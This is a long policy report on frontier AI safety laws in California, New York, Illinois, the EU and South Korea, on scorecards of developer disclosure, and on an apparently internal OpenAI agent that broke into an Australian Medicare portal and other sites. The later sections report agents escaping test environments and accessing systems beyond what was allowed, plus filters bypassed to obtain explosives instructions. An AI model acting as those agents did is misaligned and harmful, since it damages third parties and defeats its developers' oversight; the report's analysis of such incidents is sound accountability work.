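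SB 53 covers extreme risks. A "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have caused the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't require developers to report how readily their models write fraudulent messages to bank customers, though such fraud is far more common than any catastrophe.

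Fining a developer for breaking its own rules rewards vague rules, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to delay any release after a failed biology test. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat. A developer may weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

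New York copied most of this. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires slightly more, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements later. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version drops that ban.

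### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

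The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

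However, the audit covers compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask a model 200 biology questions before each release. The auditor checks that staff asked the questions and handled the results as promised. The developer could still pass if the questions were too easy to reveal a danger. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements, but the law doesn't oblige the developer to accept them.

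California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

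Neither law guarantees work for these organisations. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers can operate in California without hiring one. Recognised organisations must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in any model. The law offers developers a modest incentive to be audited, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

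Illinois made outside audits compulsory two months before Newsom signed California's law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, nonetheless calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. California's law adds a way to decide who is qualified to do these audits. Illinois leaves that decision largely to the developer that hires the auditor, so the two laws would work better together than alone.

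### Incidents, filings and fines

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. All three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

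The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under the state laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's servers and copied its customer records, the incident would therefore often fall outside the definition, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. European duties are broader, since the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

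Large developers must also send the states summaries, usually every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These could be the most valuable filings, because companies often use a powerful model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and outsiders have no other way to learn about it.

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. For a company of that size, the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost more than the state penalty. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue under the penalty clauses, so enforcement also depends on how interested that official is in AI.

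New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, list their main owners and name a contact person whom regulators can call with questions. Developers that don't comply must pay $1,000 a day.

South Korea's law is closer to the European one in design but to the American ones in scale. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a way of handling accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Larger foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine would be a minor expense even for a small developer, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

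### Open weights from a developer with no European office

The laws are easiest to apply to a company like OpenAI, which has European offices and customers and can switch its models off. A Chinese developer of open-weight models may have no offices or customers in Europe and no way to switch off models that people have already downloaded.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains the model from the earlier example, with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and uploads its weights to Hugging Face. The company has no office or staff in Europe. A German health insurer downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on old claims and builds an assistant for its customers.

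The Hangzhou company must carry out the evaluation. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. The Act applies even if the model is free, as long as the company offers it as part of its business. The open licence makes little difference because, although open-weight developers are exempt from some paperwork, the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, according to Arab48. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and responds to the AI Office.

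The insurer doesn't have to evaluate the model, because using a model in a product doesn't make a company the model's provider. Fine-tuning it could, but under the Commission's guidelines this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For this model, a third is 8 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than any insurer would use. The threshold makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a poor measure of danger. The researchers who removed Kimi K2.5's refusals spent less than $500 on computing, so a company that did the same to the Hangzhou model would stay far below the threshold.

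All this could change if the Hangzhou company's licence clearly bars people from distributing or using its model in the EU. If the insurer builds its product on the model anyway, it counts as the model's provider under the guidelines and would owe an evaluation that it almost certainly couldn't carry out. A European firm should therefore read the licence before it downloads the weights.

The Commission's legal powers fully cover the Hangzhou company, so it can demand documents, impose a fine and order the company to withdraw the model. The fine would be hard to collect if the company has no European assets, because courts in one country seldom enforce another government's penalties. Italy's data protection authority faced this problem in January 2025, when DeepSeek told it that the company didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to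 stop processing Italians' data, which affected the app but not the weights that people had already downloaded. A recall of the Hangzhou model wouldn't remove downloaded copies either.

The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and if the weights are open, it doesn't need the developer's help to get a copy. It could test the released model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But it would still lack the company's records of its training data and earlier tests, and European taxpayers would pay for testing that the developer was required to do.

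German authorities can act against the insurer, but mainly over the product it built. If the insurer used the system to set health insurance premiums, the Act would class the system as high-risk, and the insurer would have to show that it was accurate, robust and secure. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. After that, European firms may start asking developers for test results before buying or downloading a model, which could put more pressure on the Hangzhou company than an unpaid fine would.

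American state law wouldn't help, because the model falls below the threshold. Even if it were above the threshold, companies that only host or build on someone else's model don't count as frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So in both Europe and New York, the businesses a regulator could most easily reach aren't required to do the evaluation.

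### European enforcement up to December 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of the model for security work, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access. The British institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no comparable law behind it.

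On paper, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and fine a company that refuses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, including OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it had to comply at once.

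The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and covered the missing summaries and copyright.

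News reports often merged the two. Arab48, for example, describes the Commission as reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. If Mondaq is right, the larger group received questions about data and copyright, so the presence of Chinese companies doesn't show that the Commission asked any of them about dangerous capabilities. The Commission didn't publish the recipients' names, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the companies.

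In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it didn't say when they would be ready. Until they are, it will probably have to rely on contractors or the developers' own evidence.

The developers answered the August questions, and on 6 November the Commission sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many incidents involved agents escaping from their test environments, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

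The November questions appear to be the latest step against model developers under these rules. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta the same day, but The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to evaluate a model for catastrophic risks.

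Virkkunen described information requests as the normal first step and said that formal investigations could follow, so three months without a fine isn't evidence of a weak regulator. A better test will be whether the AI Office ever uses its power to evaluate a model against the developer's wishes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

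The accord describes an external auditor like the one in Illinois, and companies signed it more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due. The signatories include Meta, which rejected the European Code. But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, and a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law, whereas in Illinois it would face a fine of up to $1 million.

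The accord could gain some legal force through California's SB 53. If a signatory writes its promises into the safety framework that the law requires, the state can fine it for breaking them. A company that takes the accord seriously has little reason not to do this, so the published frameworks will be a fair indication of which signatories take it seriously.

### Confidential filings and the public

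Much of the information reported under these laws never becomes public. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full Model Report, while the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Critics object that the public learns nothing from this. From 2027, California will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine the details and remove the companies' names. If the report for 2027 lists two incidents, a hospital choosing between two models won't be able to tell whether either model was involved. Outside researchers also won't be able to check whether the regulator reacted sensibly.

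The usual argument against full publication, as with China's confidential assessments, is that it would help attackers. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, a report on how a model got past its monitoring may describe a weakness that still exists in other companies' systems.

This reply is convincing for the details of working attacks, jailbreaks and biological tests. It is much weaker for basic facts, such as the model's name, who tested it, for how long, and whether it crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, because these give an attacker almost no help. SB 53 already requires developers to include some of these facts in the public report on each new model, so the objection applies mainly to incidents and internal use, where the public gets neither names nor results.

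Secrecy also means the public must rely on the regulator to be well informed, and Virkkunen's remark about learning of cases from the press suggests that the Commission isn't always well informed. Journalists and outside researchers found things that the confidential reports had missed or hadn't made clear. Illinois comes closest to a compromise, because its auditors will see the unredacted documents and the public will see the auditors' report. But the developer makes the redactions, and even the state will receive only the redacted copy.

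## Counting and rating what developers disclose

Regulators keep most of what they receive confidential, so anyone comparing developers' safety work depends on what the developers choose to publish. Four groups have tried to measure this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, counted how many Chinese models came with a published safety result. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on their openness about how they build and sell their models. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' frameworks for handling extreme risks.

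### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis examined models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
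| The same, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a result that counted nor a complete absence | 13 | 1.5% |

The last row is the total minus the 31 and the 813. These 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety that didn't meet the firm's rule for what counts as a result.

In Arab48, the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They ignored general claims that a company had trained a model safely or evaluated it. They did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

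That last choice lowers the percentage a good deal. If a company releases one model in ten versions and publishes thorough test results for only the largest, it scores 10%. A competitor that releases two models and publishes one toxicity score for one of them scores 50%, though it has disclosed far less. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, since companies name and divide their releases differently.

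The rule is still defensible for users, because a company that downloads one version of a model can't safely rely on a test of another. DeepSeek's V3.1, for example, was easier to hijack than the older R1-0528. But the 3.6% is the share of releases that have their own test result, and people quoting it often want to know how many important models were publicly tested by their developers. If the 857 releases came from families averaging five releases each, and the 31 results all came from different families, about 18% of the families would have a result.

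The total also includes 116 research models and covers releases going back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests for a language model. But the rule is broad, and a toxicity score counts as much as a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen.

More worryingly, 22 of the 31 results came after launch. By then, many people may already have downloaded the weights.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This is much stronger evidence for the charge of poor disclosure than the 3.6% figure, because it concerns the most capable models and doesn't change with the number of variants.

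SemiAnalysis gave no American figures, so its count does not compare China with the United States. Setting 3.6% against the system cards for GPT-6 Astra or Claude would compare every Chinese variant with a few American flagships. A fair comparison would also have to include all the small models that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia release. The many news reports of the count are not independent confirmation of it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) and Arab48's article both relay a Reuters story from 9 October.

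### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the 2025 edition of this index, the researchers scored 13 companies from several countries on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies.

| Company | Country | Weights of main models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Open | 95 |
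| Writer | United States | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | United States | Closed | 46 |
| Google | United States | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | United States | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | United States | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 32 |
| Meta | United States | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Some open, some closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | United States | Closed | 14 |
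| xAI | United States | Closed | 14 |

The nine American companies average 43 points and the two Chinese companies average 29. Mistral, the only European company, scored below both Chinese companies, down from 55 in 2024.

Companies that released open weights weren't always open about other things. The five companies listed as open scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the other eight, but without IBM the open group's average falls to 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more users than IBM's, all scored below the overall average.

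The index measures disclosure in general, not safety testing. Some indicators concern risks, safeguards and evaluations, but others concern training data, computing power, energy use, and what happens to a model after release. Companies disclosed least about data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models, so a low total may mainly reflect secrecy about those subjects.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* assesses DeepSeek indicator by indicator and shows how detailed the data questions are. The assessors accept that DeepSeek clarified how it acquired the training data for its V3 model, but object that it didn't separate pages it crawled itself from existing public datasets, for instance with e-books. DeepSeek also disclosed that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and said it hadn't intentionally included such material in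 the final phase of pre-training.

That is useful to copyright lawyers and to OpenAI, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether V3 would assist an attacker. A company could gain many points by fully describing its data and energy use while publishing nothing about biological risks. Another with excellent biology tests could score badly because it won't discuss its data. The total is a fair measure of general transparency, but only the risk and evaluation indicators are relevant to safety.

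### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* lists the six areas graded in the December 2025 edition: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic came first, narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all three received overall grades in the C range. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus.

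The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) finds a "substantial gap" between the top three companies and a second group of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The second group includes American companies as well as Chinese ones, and xAI and Meta got a D, as the Chinese firms did.

The institute found gaps across the second group in disclosure of risk assessments, the completeness of safety frameworks, and arrangements such as whistleblowing policies. It also saw improvements at some of these companies that could narrow the gap. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework at the time, and DeepSeek and Alibaba received failing grades in that area.

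Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which dangerous capability tests each company described and how fully. Its entry for Google's hacking tests, for example, lists eight challenges that measure four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and avoiding detection. It also notes whether the developer explained the test environment and gave baseline results. Recording these details is a better way to assess a system card than counting its pages, and it makes a "yes" in the table much more informative than a "yes" in SemiAnalysis's count.

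The overall grade mixes disclosure with conduct. For example, Anthropic lost credit partly for starting to train on users' conversations by default, which is a reasonable privacy complaint, but Anthropic had disclosed the practice. The panel also gave every company a very poor mark for existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI more intelligent than people. The institute campaigns on that danger, and someone who thinks the danger is remote would weight the six areas differently.

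Binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than their Western counterparts, according to the institute, as quoted by Asia Financial. The ranking does not show this strength. The rules raise the companies' grades, though the Chinese state deserves more of the credit than the companies do.

The panel relied largely on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that tests in secret and doesn't answer the survey looks much like one that doesn't test. The grades are also a year old and predate GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's risk policy.

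### SaferAI and the companies with no framework to rate

SaferAI rated 12 published safety frameworks in 2025, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them internally. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI followed with 33%, and xAI had 18% in the ratings SaferAI released that July.

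Even the highest-rated companies scored poorly because SaferAI asked for things that hardly any AI company provides. Most frameworks don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability level at which the company would stop development, and they lack a systematic way to look for unknown risks. SaferAI calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

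SaferAI rated the wording of the promises companies make in their frameworks. A company could therefore score well without ever running the tests it describes, and one that tests carefully but doesn't write down its thresholds would score badly. The rating also omits every company that has no framework, so a company's absence is as informative as a score.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. By August 2025, 12 had done so. They included South Korea's Naver, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Canada's Cohere, but not Mistral or any Chinese company.

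Three of the 20 signatories were Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them was among the 12. If the 12 had been chosen at random from the 20, the chance of excluding all three would have been about 5%. Other companies also broke the promise, including Mistral, Samsung and IBM.

IBM's absence is striking, given its 95 points for transparency. It may have thought that a policy on catastrophic risks didn't apply to the fairly small models it makes for business customers, but it had signed the same commitment as the others.

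### Four companies across the scorecards

| | SemiAnalysis, 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not covered | 46 points, 4th of 13 | 1st of 8 | 35%, 1st of 12 |
| DeepSeek | Included in the count | 32 points, 8th | D, second group | No framework to rate |
| xAI | Not covered | 14 points, joint last | D, second group | 18% |
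| Mistral | Not covered | 18 points, 11th | Not covered | No framework to rate |

Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades but fourth on transparency in general. It publishes long accounts of its tests but discloses much less about its data and computing. The institute didn't grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, which all rank ahead of Anthropic on transparency, so part of the drop comes from comparing it with different companies.

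DeepSeek disclosed more than xAI about how its models were built, but less about what it would do about a dangerous one. It had more than twice as many points as xAI for transparency, helped by detailed technical papers. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies a D but listed xAI first. By then xAI had published a framework for handling extreme risks and DeepSeek had not.

Mistral avoids poor ratings mainly because most scorecards leave it out. The Future of Life Institute's list has Chinese companies near the bottom and no European ones, so a European buyer who looked only at that list could mistake Mistral's absence for a good record. The one index that covers Mistral puts it near the bottom. This may change, because Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to writing a safety framework for any model with systemic risk.

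### How much a developer's own documents prove

All four scorecards depend on documents written by the companies themselves. These differ a great deal in how much they prove.

In a public description of its models and training, summarised by Arab48, DeepSeek says that it evaluates safety, runs adversarial tests, uses specialised data to align models with human values, and has internal systems for managing risk. It also admits that it can't fully prevent false answers. These claims may be true, but none is a test result for a particular model, so readers can't check them and SemiAnalysis didn't count them.

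DeepSeek has also published an unfavorable result about its own model. *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project newsletter Lingua Sinica, cites the company's technical papers, which report that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company has little reason to invent such a number, and the figure fits what CAISI found when it tested R1-0528.

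DeepSeek said that its "risk control system", a set of filters around the model, had solved the problem. Staff at the China Media Project then used DeepSeek's own website, where the filters were presumably running, and got accurate instructions for making explosives and poisons in about five minutes. OpenAI closed their accounts after a single prompt of the same kind. These informal attempts don't measure a success rate, but they show that the filters were unreliable and that DeepSeek's disclosure, though honest about the model, was too optimistic about the filters.

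In this case, better disclosure accompanied a worse result. A scorecard that rewards disclosure should credit DeepSeek for publishing the figure, even though the figure should worry a buyer. A company's safest course is to publish nothing if readers mark it down for every failure it discloses.

The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, to measure how much the model helps. The institute was right to point this out, but an omission like this is much easier to notice at a company that describes its tests in detail than at one that describes none.

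Some safety results also help sell the product. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 could write exploits, and Axios noted that, of the models Z.ai had tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench. The company also claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The same results that can warn network defenders may persuade a security firm to buy the model. Z.ai chose which competitors to include, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. Still, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) counted two steps Z.ai took in little more than a month among the most significant any Chinese developer has taken on frontier safety.

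### Do Chinese developers disclose less?

The evidence indicates that, up to September 2026, the leading Chinese companies had published incomplete results from tests of dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis found no Chinese frontier model with published results covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute had found no hacking tests in what DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published about their main models in 2025. The state's tests don't fill the gap, because CAICT anonymises most of its results.

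In 2025, no Chinese company had a safety framework that METR or SaferAI could include in their reviews. DeepSeek, a major Chinese developer, has had a framework since December 2026, though its thresholds are weak.

The claim is doubtful when it comes to disclosure about how companies build their models. DeepSeek scores 32 points, close to OpenAI's 35 and ahead of Meta, Mistral and xAI. The index includes only two Chinese companies, so their average of 29 is weak evidence about the rest of China's industry.

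All four lists count only public disclosure. Chinese providers must by law give assessment results to their regulator, so a company may test a model, report the results and still score zero on every list. Readers can conclude from the scorecards that the public knows less about Chinese models, but not how much less the developers know.

### Nationality against the other explanations

If the Chinese companies do disclose less, the cause could be another trait they share, such as releasing open weights, rather than their country. One way to test this is to divide the 13 companies in the transparency index in different ways and see which division best separates high scores from low ones.

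The share of variation is a standard measure of this. It is 0% if both groups have the same average and 100% if all companies within each group have identical scores. In symbols,

share = Σ *n*ᵍ (*m*ᵍ − *m*)² / Σ (*s* − *m*)²

where *m* is the average of all 13 scores, *s* is each company's score, and *n*ᵍ and *m*ᵍ are the size and average of each group. For nationality, the top of the fraction comes to about 323 and the bottom to about 6,959, which gives just under 5%.

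| Division | First group's average | Second group's average | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 2 Chinese companies: 29 | 11 others: 43 | 5% |
| Size | 5 listed companies: 46 | 8 unlisted: 37 | 4% |
| Openness | 5 open: 50 | 8 closed or mixed: 35 | 10% |
| Business model | 5 selling mainly to businesses: 58 | 8 others: 30 | 35% |

The five developers in the last row are IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon and Mistral. Business model predicts disclosure best, by a wide margin. A plausible reason is that business customers such as banks have compliance departments that ask where a model's data came from, which someone using Grok on a phone doesn't do.

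The classification is rough. Anthropic and Alibaba's cloud division also sell largely to businesses, and Mistral, which is in the group, scored 18. "Listed" is only a stand-in for size. Thirteen companies are too few for precise conclusions, and IBM alone strongly affects the last two rows. Still, American scores range from 14 to 95, so knowing that a company is American is almost no help in predicting its transparency.

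On safety testing, the top three companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are all American, and none of the three Chinese companies is near them. But three companies drawn at random from the eight in the index would all be American about 18% of the time. Openness also fits the grades nearly as well as nationality does, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their main models closed, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta were known mainly for open ones.

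Two models are exceptions to the averages. OpenAI's gpt-oss has open weights, and the company still published its worst-case tests for biology and hacking. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, and the Future of Life Institute found no hacking tests for it. These cases suggest that disclosure depends more on the developer than on whether the weights are open, but two models are too few to separate the effect of the company from the effect of its country.

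A developer's country could also affect disclosure more through law than through attitude. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, and Chinese law requires nothing similar. An American lead in next year's scorecards may therefore reflect only a difference in legal requirements. Comparisons between companies under the same rules will be more informative, and xAI and Anthropic, which are subject to the same laws, already differ widely in what they disclose.

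Z.ai is the hardest case for all four explanations. It published hacking results for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but not for GLM-5.2 in June. Its nationality, openness and business hadn't changed in between, and its size can't have changed much. But GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking, and CAISI had pointed out the missing results in July. Either could have prompted Z.ai to publish. If CAISI's comment did, outside testers can get a Chinese developer to publish more without having any power over it.

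## Disclosure after incidents that cross borders

The scorecards measure what developers publish about their models and the tests they planned. In 2026, American models broke into the computers of other organisations, including some abroad, during training or testing. After such a breach, the developer holds most of the evidence, and the victim's government may have little power over the developer.

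In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

### From the breach to the hearing

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The model lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). The portal holds aggregate statistics,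 and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which led the company to search the records of billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

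| Step | Date | Australian duty | American duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | Unclear whether the access broke the law | None to report, since OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| OpenAI documents the breach | By 12 August | None to report | No general federal duty to disclose, and almost certainly none under California law |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | Voluntary | Voluntary |
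| Kwon appears before the committee | 6 October | Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Kwon | None |

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, while Arab48 relays the Associated Press' view that this is unclear. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government, as the victim, could presumably have reported it.

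OpenAI had no obligation to send the September email. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the New York and Illinois reporting requirements hadn't taken effect. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, had already told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws wouldn't cover OpenAI's earlier incidents. The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of incident, but companies report them to EU authorities rather than the Australian government.

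#### Where the 83 days went

Services Australia got the email 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the breach. A reporting deadline alone would have removed less than a third of the delay. Reducing the rest depended on OpenAI noticing sooner what its agents had done.

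OpenAI says it has since improved on both counts. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, the week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about a new hack within 48 hours. The faster report is a large improvement, but the hack means that OpenAI's agents were still causing such incidents three months after the Medicare breach.

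Kwon explained the 29 days by saying that the company wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the victims. That is a reasonable concern, because an early notice can be wrong. But the September email was late and still seems to have been wrong in saying that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) described the incident publicly, and according to Anews' summary of that post, the model did access credentials. An agency needs to know this at once so that it can change its passwords.

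The Australian government's first account also needed correcting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the agent's contact with three other agencies' websites looked "entirely normal", but OpenAI's post lists those agencies among the organisations affected by unauthorised activity. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the hearing the count had reached at least five federal and state websites, and that some of their data was non-public.

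Services Australia had not detected the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So OpenAI was the only party that could have told the public, and no law required it to do so.

### What Australia has done since

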